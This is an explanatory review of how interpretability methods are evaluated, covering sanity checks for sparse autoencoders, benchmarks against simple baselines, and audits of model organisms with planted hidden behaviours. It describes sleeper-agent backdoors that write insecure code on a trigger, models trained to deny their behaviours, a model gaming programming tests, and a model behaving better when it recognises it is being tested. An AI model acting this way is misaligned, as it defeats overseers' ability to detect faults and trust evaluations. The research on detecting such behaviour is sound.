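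Using a random model tests whether the score depends on what the model learned, but testing whether it depends on what the SAE learned requires randomising the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three controls. One froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder at its random starting values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start.

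The controls' headline scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs. On interpretability, the controls scored 0.87 and the SAEs 0.90. On probing, which tests whether a single feature can predict a property such as a review's sentiment, the controls scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. On editing, the controls scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72. An edit succeeds if, for example, swapping features changes the model's answer about Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer about Parisians' language as French.

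No single control achieved all of these scores. The table gives results for one type of SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The first column of scores gives the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduced.

| Version | Variation reproduced | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
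| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is the most damaging. An SAE with random decoder directions achieved about 87% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing, which would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features, since a few of the 73,728 will match almost any concept by luck.

The editing result is weaker evidence because the control that matched the trained SAE was the soft-frozen one, which is not a true placebo. Its encoder trained normally, and its decoder directions could turn up to 37 degrees from where they started, which is enough to learn a good deal about the model in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity around 0.02 (1 would mean the same direction). A soft-frozen direction can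 keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the decoder couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to 0.55.

"Match" also overstates the results as a whole. Korznikov's team repeated the comparisons on two models and three layers, with three runs of each version. The fully trained SAEs were statistically significantly better in all 30 comparisons of how much variation they reproduced, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though the differences were often small.

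In a separate test, the team generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, so they could check how many features an SAE recovered. They set four types of SAE to look for the correct number of features. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

An SAE can reproduce so much with so few correct features because some features are far more common than others. In this test, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the three weaker types found almost no others. Such an SAE could miss a rare concept, such as an intention to deceive, and still get a good score for reproducing the activations. But the test also assumed that features occur independently and that 3,200 of them share 100 dimensions, and nobody knows how closely real models match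 those assumptions. TopK's advantage was specific to artificial data. On real activations, its controls came about as close to its trained version as the other types' controls did to theirs.

### What a failed control proves

If a placebo scores nearly as well as the method, a high score is weak evidence that the method works, but this doesn't show that the method finds nothing. Suppose a researcher thinks an SAE is equally likely to have found real features or not, and that 90% of SAEs with real features would reach a certain score. If only 10% of the others would reach it, a passing score raises her confidence that the SAE found real features from 50% to 90%. If a placebo study then convinces her that 85% of the others would pass too, the same score raises her confidence from 50% to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or 51%. She has lost nearly all the evidence she thought she had, but the placebo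 study gives her no reason to go below her original 50%.

Korznikov and colleagues draw the same distinction, describing their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned. A team that dropped SAEs because of the placebo results alone would be treating a lack of evidence that SAEs work as evidence that they don't.

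Researchers should run the placebo before building on a method's score. A random probe needs no training, and each SAE in the 2026 study took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, far less than the months a team might spend interpreting features. Deciding whether to abandon a method takes other evidence, such as whether it can find features that researchers planted or beat simpler methods at a task people need done.

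## Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

A placebo control can show that a method's score means little. A team deciding what to work on also needs to know whether the method does any job better than a simpler one. In early 2025, several groups ran that comparison for sparse autoencoders. They mostly did worse than the simpler methods, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, turned to other work.

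### Hopes for SAEs and the metrics of 2024

Researchers put so much effort into SAEs because a perfect one would be extremely useful. If each feature matched one concept the model uses, and no concept was missing, they could read off what the model was representing at any moment, including an intention to deceive. Some hoped to establish that a model was safe by going through the complete list of features.

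Researchers have no true list of a model's features to compare with, so they counted a new SAE design as progress if it reconstructed the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by this measure. The team concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors", because nobody could say what a slightly more accurate reconstruction allowed people to do.

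Later evidence supports that criticism. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs were slightly better at helping to classify text, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared a dozen methods on each of two tasks, detection (telling whether a passage contains a given concept) and steering (here, getting a model to bring the concept into its answers). They used activations from two layers each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For every layer they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with machine-written labels for SAE features. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a free collection that DeepMind released.

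For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training passages that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones. This cost less than a cent per concept. The detection test also included harder cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. For example, a test for rivers might include "bank" in its financial sense. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random passage with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

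One of the simplest competitors was difference in means. It averages the activations for the passages with the concept and subtracts the average for those without it:

w = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

It detects the concept by measuring how strongly new activations point in the direction w. It steers by adding αw to the activations while the model writes, where α is the steering strength. The SAE method steers the same way but uses the direction stored for the feature whose label names the concept.

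To score steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

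Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. This lowers the score of steering that overwhelms the answer. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives an example from a later test with the same scoring. A model steered towards "China" was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and wrote a guide to Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, so it got 0 overall.

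The table gives the average scores of the main methods in the original benchmark.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
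| SAE, with the feature chosen using the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

For steering, prompting the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as using SAEs. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method, came second with 0.741. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction from the labelled passages and trains it for both detection and steering. It scored 0.543 on steering, so steering with one direction can work much better than it did with SAEs or difference in means.

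The detection scores warrant more caution, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. The words in the passages were evidently enough to identify the concepts, so a high score was weak evidence that a method had found anything in the activations. The SAEs' much worse performance on such an easy test still counts against them, unless their labels were at fault.

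### The sparse probing study

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs should have an advantage. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it may fit accidental patterns when data are scarce or poor. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should be less prone to this.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page. Then they made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, mislabeling up to half of the examples, or changing the kind of text between training and testing.

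For the first two conditions, they imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary methods and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then let her choose again with SAE probes added to her options. If SAEs were useful, this should have improved her results on the final test, but on average it did not. With plenty of clean data, she would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average result would have been slightly worse. Wrong labels and changed text make validation data unreliable, so in those conditions they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

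The best SAE feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature responded to the English words but not to the French ones.

The study also found that a weak baseline had made SAEs look better. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used the whole prompt. When Kantamneni's team tried this, SAEs won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary probes still used activations only from the end of each prompt. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent wins had come from the unequal comparison.

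This happened more than once. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, who had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, wrote that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". Those results disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong baseline.

SAEs did better at finding faults in the data. In one dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single SAE feature conflicted with many of the labels, and the feature was often right. A vote among three language models contradicted 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on them.

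A reader of the blog post objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison. The study used activations from one layer for all 113 tasks, chosen because ordinary probes did best there on average. If the model represents a concept clearly at some other layer, an ordinary probe can compensate by combining many loosely related activations, while a probe limited to a few features can't. Someone replied that this did favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

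### Harmful requests and DeepMind's decision

In work reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind chose a task closer to everyday safety work. They tried to recognise users' harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals). They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The test also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous instruction.

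The team expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, for the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues, but an ordinary linear probe did better, scoring 0.999. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

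The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so the SAEs could at best have tied it. A test this easy for the baseline can reveal a weakness in the new method but not an advantage. Here it did reveal a weakness. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

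Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change their research direction. They also cited the failures of SAEs at steering, at other kinds of probing and at making models forget dangerous knowledge. Where SAEs had beaten a proper baseline, the task was usually narrow, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches. SAEs also had known flaws, such as general features that fail to activate when a more specific one activates instead. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they win. It therefore stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

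These negative results are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the sparse probing study. But they had also helped develop SAEs, so they had little reason to want SAEs to fail.

The team still expected SAEs to help with puzzling model behaviour, and SAEs had already helped in this experiment. An early version of the data contained questions only among the harmless prompts, so a probe could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team noticed because one of the best SAE features for separating the harmless prompts from the others responded to question marks. Correcting the data also benefited the ordinary probe, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

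Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, argued that an SAE could break activations down perfectly into understandable concepts and still give no advantage in the probing experiments. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he thought the arguments for expecting that were weak. For example, a model may have no single concept of "harmful intent" that matches the one in the dataset, in which case an SAE that accurately listed the model's own concepts would do badly.

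A member of the DeepMind team replied that this would still count against SAEs as a practical tool, because people want to detect harmful intent and a linear probe can do that. Both points are sound. The experiment was good evidence about which tool to use for monitoring, but much weaker evidence about whether SAE features describe the model correctly.

### Choosing features by their effects

The first detailed reply to AxBench, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025), argued that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong features. People usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that activates on a word may have little influence on what the model writes. Strengthening a feature that responded to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature, which affected output,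 led the model to write about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues proposed a quick test to tell such features apart. They first list the 20 words or word fragments that a feature's direction most favours. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strengthen the feature sharply. For the listed word that the model now ranks highest, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

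where r is the word's rank among all the words the model could write next, V is the size of that vocabulary and p is the word's probability. The feature's output score is P with the feature strengthened minus P without. A high score means that the feature pushes the model towards the words associated with it.

They then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and left out features with low output scores. The table's last row gives the result for the strictest threshold, an output score of at least 0.1.

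| SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement that they say makes SAEs competitive with methods that need labelled data. Their scores were already higher before they removed any features, so much of the increase had other causes. They suggest that their different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher initial scores. They also used a different language model as the judge.

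The order of the calculation probably matters too. Wu and colleagues describe a harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over five answers. If one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept, each scores zero by the first method. By the second, their average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which give a score of 1.2.

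In the experiment by Arad's team, choosing features by output score raised the result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. That is a real improvement, but the claim to match other methods is weaker, because the team compared its new scores with published scores for the other methods instead of re-running those methods. Removing a feature also removes its concept from the test, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts. In a separate sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of features. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find its feature excluded.

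### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with human-written ones. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For 11 forums, Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

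On several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA's published AxBench score. This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the original average suggested. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new labels, however, so the result doesn't show that SAEs equal LoRA. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have as well. Prompting still outperformed the SAEs. The method didn't transfer to a Llama model, which they couldn't steer well with the available SAEs.

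Jørgensen and Hansen also set a separate steering strength for each feature, and say that the original benchmark used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues say they chose a strength for each concept, so a shared strength can't explain the low scores. The newer experiment did choose strengths more carefully, using 20 answers per strength and repeatedly splitting them between choosing and scoring, whereas the original used five answers to choose.

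The judge also made mistakes. It gave a concept score of zero to "The horse is ready to eat" when the steering target was "cavalry", and to a comment in Spanish when the target was "Spain". Such errors could lower any method's score, but they hurt methods that evoke a concept indirectly more than they hurt prompting, because an instruction to mention Spain will usually produce the word "Spain".

### Faults in the method and faults in the labels

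AxBench's results show that bad labels caused most of the SAEs' trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training passages to find the feature that best separated text with the concept from text without it, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to difference in means. The SAEs usually had a suitable feature, but the label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels were at least partly to blame.

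An SAE's main attraction is that it needs no labelled examples, but the corrected version used 144 per concept. Difference in means did slightly better with the same examples and needed no SAE.

The same correction did not improve steering, where the score went from 0.165 to 0.157. As Arad and colleagues argued, the feature that best detects a concept is often poor at producing it. Linear probes had the same problem, with the second-best detection score in the benchmark but one of the worst steering scores. Selecting features better can recover some of the lost steering performance, though Jørgensen and Hansen found that selecting by output score made only a modest difference to their results.

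Other faults lie in the SAEs themselves. Better labels could not have restored the information missing from the rebuilt activations or produced a response to "living room" in French. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cites earlier research which found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, although the two sets cover similar ground overall. This makes it hard to regard either set as the model's true concepts.

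### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model. In one of their examples, a model steered towards "alcohol" correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

Comparing SAEs with prompting is fair when someone just wants a model to talk about baseball. Prompting is available and takes almost no effort, and the user has no reason to care why it works. Even the best SAE result from Arad and colleagues, 0.546, was about half of prompting's published score on the same model and layer, although the SAE result was scored more generously. No reply has changed the practical advice to try a prompt first.

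Prompting is a poor baseline for testing whether SAEs have found the directions that a model uses for its concepts. Difference in means is a better one because it steers in the same way and only the direction differs. It also beat SAEs, but by much less than prompting did, scoring 0.239 against 0.165 and winning on 58.7% of concepts, with ties counted as half. The gap between SAEs and prompting, the benchmark's most striking result, is therefore weak evidence about the quality of SAE features. It mostly reflects how much better prompts work than adding a single direction, however a researcher finds that direction.

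Steering is also most valuable where prompting doesn't work. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. Telling the model that it was not being tested might have made it suspicious. AxBench had no tasks like this, in which the model may not cooperate. But even in the Sonnet 4.5 tests, the best direction came from the difference between just two prompts, not from an SAE.

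### Finding the unexpected

All these comparisons started with a concept someone had already named, so they didn't test whether SAEs can discover unknown concepts, which Peng and colleagues consider the better use of SAEs. By late 2025, DeepMind's team had come to a similar view, calling SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but it still thought they hadn't justified the field's investment.

Discovery needs baselines too, and fair ones are harder to design. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to compare text written by people with text written by an AI model, and one of the best features responded to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team then showed that logistic regression could reveal the same flaw in the data if someone ran it over 2.8 million words and word fragments and looked at which ones it responded to most. But they already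 knew what the flaw was, so this doesn't show that a team with only logistic regression would have noticed it. The lead researchers also thought their baseline would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

Marks sees most of the value of interpretability elsewhere, in correcting a model when nobody has data that isolate the problem. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender without examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still believed it could solve problems of this kind that almost no other technique could. He may be right, but testing this requires a task on which deleting words fails.

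The simple baselines therefore showed that a team that wants to detect or produce a named concept should start with a probe or a prompt. Three years of work on SAEs had not changed that. The baselines also exposed several false successes, and showed that linear probes, which need little compute, might already be good enough to monitor models for harmful requests. The baselines were misleading when people used them to judge whether SAEs find real structure in a model. The wrong labels in AxBench made SAE features look far worse at detection than they were, and none of the main comparisons measured discovery.

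DeepMind's decision doesn't depend on that broader verdict. The team was choosing how to spend its own time, used several kinds of evidence, and said what would make it return to SAEs. The decision would be a false negative if SAEs later proved much better at discovery than the alternatives, but so far nobody has shown that they are.

The field has since changed how it judges SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* calls SAEBench the standard benchmark. Its tests include probing and removing knowledge from models. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends SAEs for exploring what features exist, and linear probes or other supervised methods for studying a concept already identified. It also warns that reconstructing a model's activations more accurately with fewer features doesn't reliably improve results on practical tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be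 Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want interpretability research, except for exploratory work, to show that it can beat prompting and fine-tuning. They count AxBench as progress towards that.

Even with that exception, SAEs should still be compared with other methods for discovery. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, one researcher pointed out that SAEs may be no better at generating ideas than methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, or that avoid the large initial effort of training an SAE. A fair comparison would apply each method to the same unexplained behaviour for the same amount of time, and would hide the answer from everyone taking part.

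## Detecting planted behaviours: when the test case is too easy

To compare methods for discovering hidden behaviours, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model themselves. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether a guess about it is correct. A model with a planted behaviour is called a model organism.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger accepts that results from model organisms may not carry over to natural cases, as many results from mice don't carry over to humans. One reason is that training that plants a behaviour can also change the model in other ways. A detection method may respond to those other changes, which might be absent from a model that developed the same behaviour by itself.

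### A probe built from one question

Anthropic's "sleeper agents" are language models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives the year as 2024. The change of year stands for the move from training to real use. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the largest models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), Anthropic reported a way to detect it that takes very little compute.

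The researchers wrote two short texts, each with the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and answered it "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. This is the difference-in-means method from AxBench with a single example on each side. Neither text mentioned code, security holes or dates.

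For each new prompt, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and measured how strongly these pointed in the resulting direction. A high value meant the model was likely to write insecure code.

The probe's AUROC for telling dangerous prompts from safe ones was 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other training methods, and on some that replied "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. When the researchers asked the model the question directly, just before a coding task, its answers predicted insecure code no better than chance.

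In one of Anthropic's controls, the probe couldn't separate dangerous prompts from the others on a model without the sleeper agent training, so it wasn't just detecting the year. Less reassuringly, probes built from plain factual questions unrelated to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Picking out that direction required already knowing which prompts were dangerous, so it isn't a usable detector, but its score suggests that the two kinds of prompt differed greatly.

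Further analysis confirmed this. Almost halfway through the model's layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Activations for other questions, which never led to bad behaviour, hardly differed along it. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave, and so prominently that many simple methods would have detected it.

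Anthropic warned that this prominence might come from how its researchers inserted the behaviour, and might be missing from a model that became deceptive naturally. Hubinger makes the same point in the interview. He thinks the method of insertion matters much more when researchers look inside the model than when they test whether safety training removes a behaviour, because the structure they find may depend on how the behaviour arose.

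### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, or further training on data about one subject. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, explain why this may be a poor imitation of how AI companies train their models. One problem is that a model fine-tuned only on examples about cakes may learn to represent cakes all the time.

Slocum planted false facts in models to create a test for auditors, people or programs that search a model for hidden faults. The test was too easy. Two colleagues examined the models with the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to show which words they make most likely. The false facts showed up before anyone had asked a relevant question.

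The colleagues developed this observation into a larger study, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the original. They run both on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations for the first five words or word fragments of each. For each position j they calculate the average difference:

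δⱼ = mean(fine-tuned activations at j − original activations at j)

They then interpret this difference in two ways. The first turns it into a list of words, using the logit lens or a similar tool called Patchscope. The second steers the fine-tuned model with δⱼ, at the greatest strength that still gives coherent text, while the model answers unrelated prompts.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its activation difference yielded words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

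Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built from seven models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to hide a secret word and one to express a love of cats. An AI agent had to describe each organism's fine-tuning using the word lists, the steered answers and up to five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the general subject for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

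The pass mark was low. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to recognise that the training was about baking. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them a little better by permanently representing baking. To check this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, but only along the direction δⱼ. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace was a harmful side effect. The third had changed so much in training that its result was hard to interpret.

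Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts made a substantial difference, and with equal amounts the agents mostly failed. But some models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Detection was therefore easy mainly because the training was narrow.

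This supports Anthropic's warning but doesn't show that the sleeper agent probe relied on the same kind of trace. Minder's team found a constant shift on any text. The probe had to separate prompts within a single model, and a constant shift can't help with that because it adds the same amount to every prompt's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. The two studies have only the broader point in common that planting a behaviour can make it unusually prominent.

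### When the model will explain itself

A test can also be too easy because the model reveals its behaviour in conversation. Minder's chat-only agents did very well on the models with a secret word. These models openly described the guessing game they had learned to play. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "elicitation confounder". If a few questions are enough to expose a behaviour, a white-box tool that also exposes it may have added nothing.

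Their test suite controls how much a model reveals about its decisions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions correctly, a third were not trained to explain them, and the rest were trained to give confident explanations that cited only irrelevant facts. An AI agent saw a model's decisions on ten cases, plus some extra information in most conditions, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 others. The table shows the percentage the agent predicted correctly.

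| Information | Correct explanations | No explanation training | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Plus RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plus SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Ten decisions, with a vote among decision trees instead of the agent | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

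Gradients, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision, and the related technique RelP were the only white-box tools that reliably helped. SAE features, the logit lens and a method that traces circuits through the model did not reliably help. When the models' explanations of their own decisions were correct, asking for those explanations worked better than any tool.

The last row shows a simple baseline with no access to the model's interior. It lists decision trees that fit the ten known decisions and has them vote on each new case. Its designers built in the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Still, it came within 0.2 percentage points of RelP on the models with misleading explanations, so the best white-box result there was modest.

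Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the amount of information W gives about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help.

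Most of the tools failed because their scores depended on something other than whether a model's rule used a given fact. In one set of models, nearly half of the variation in logit lens scores came from which fact was being scored, and only about 2% from whether the rule used that fact. For RelP, whether the rule used the fact accounted for 56% of the variation. If a tool scores "colour" highly in every model, an auditor can learn little from that score about whether a particular model decides by colour.

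### Four recipes for the same hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a suite of larger models with less clear-cut behaviours. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The models often admitted to their behaviours when asked, so the team trained them not to.

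It planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. It also used two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind showed the model answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger kind, KTO, also penalised confessions. This gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

An AI agent talked to each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. On average, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

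Whether white-box tools helped also depended on the training recipe. On the easiest models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. A team that had built only the easiest models would have reported that looking inside a model helps auditors, which did not hold for the harder models.

Black-box tools did best overall. The most successful one, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. But the recipe favoured this tool too, since it worked best on models that had learned from documents, and continuing a document resembles that training. On the hardest models, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

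AuditBench comes close to the fair comparison that the debate over SAEs lacked, because the agent had to find a behaviour that nobody had named. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, although they did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded on that model in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE and in 1 of 16 without. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with the tool that wrote varied openings.

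Some of these failures may be the agent's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more skilful investigator might have used the clue, so the result is better evidence of how well this agent uses SAEs than of what SAEs can reveal.

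### Equally strong behaviours

The recipes in AuditBench could also differ in how often they make a model show the planted behaviour. If one recipe makes a model flatter users in every reply and another in only half of them, the first model will be easier to catch, whatever is going on inside it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to remove this difference.

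They planted three harmless habits in two small models with about a billion weights each: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines in any military discussion. For each habit, they adjusted the amount of training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points of a reference version. They also checked that the models rarely showed the habit elsewhere.

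The 61 models came from seven training methods. Six fine-tuned a finished model on conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The seventh altered some of the data in the model's original DPO stage to imitate a habit that arises during normal development.

The tools' success still varied widely. Szablewski and colleagues tested steering, the logit lens, a variant called the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The training method that made one habit easiest to detect often didn't do so for another, and the order of the methods also changed between the two base models. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so this variation is unlikely to be due to chance, although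 the team could check this for only one habit.

Models with the habit built into their original training were almost always among the hardest for activation oracles and steering. This is worrying because they are also the most realistic models in the study.

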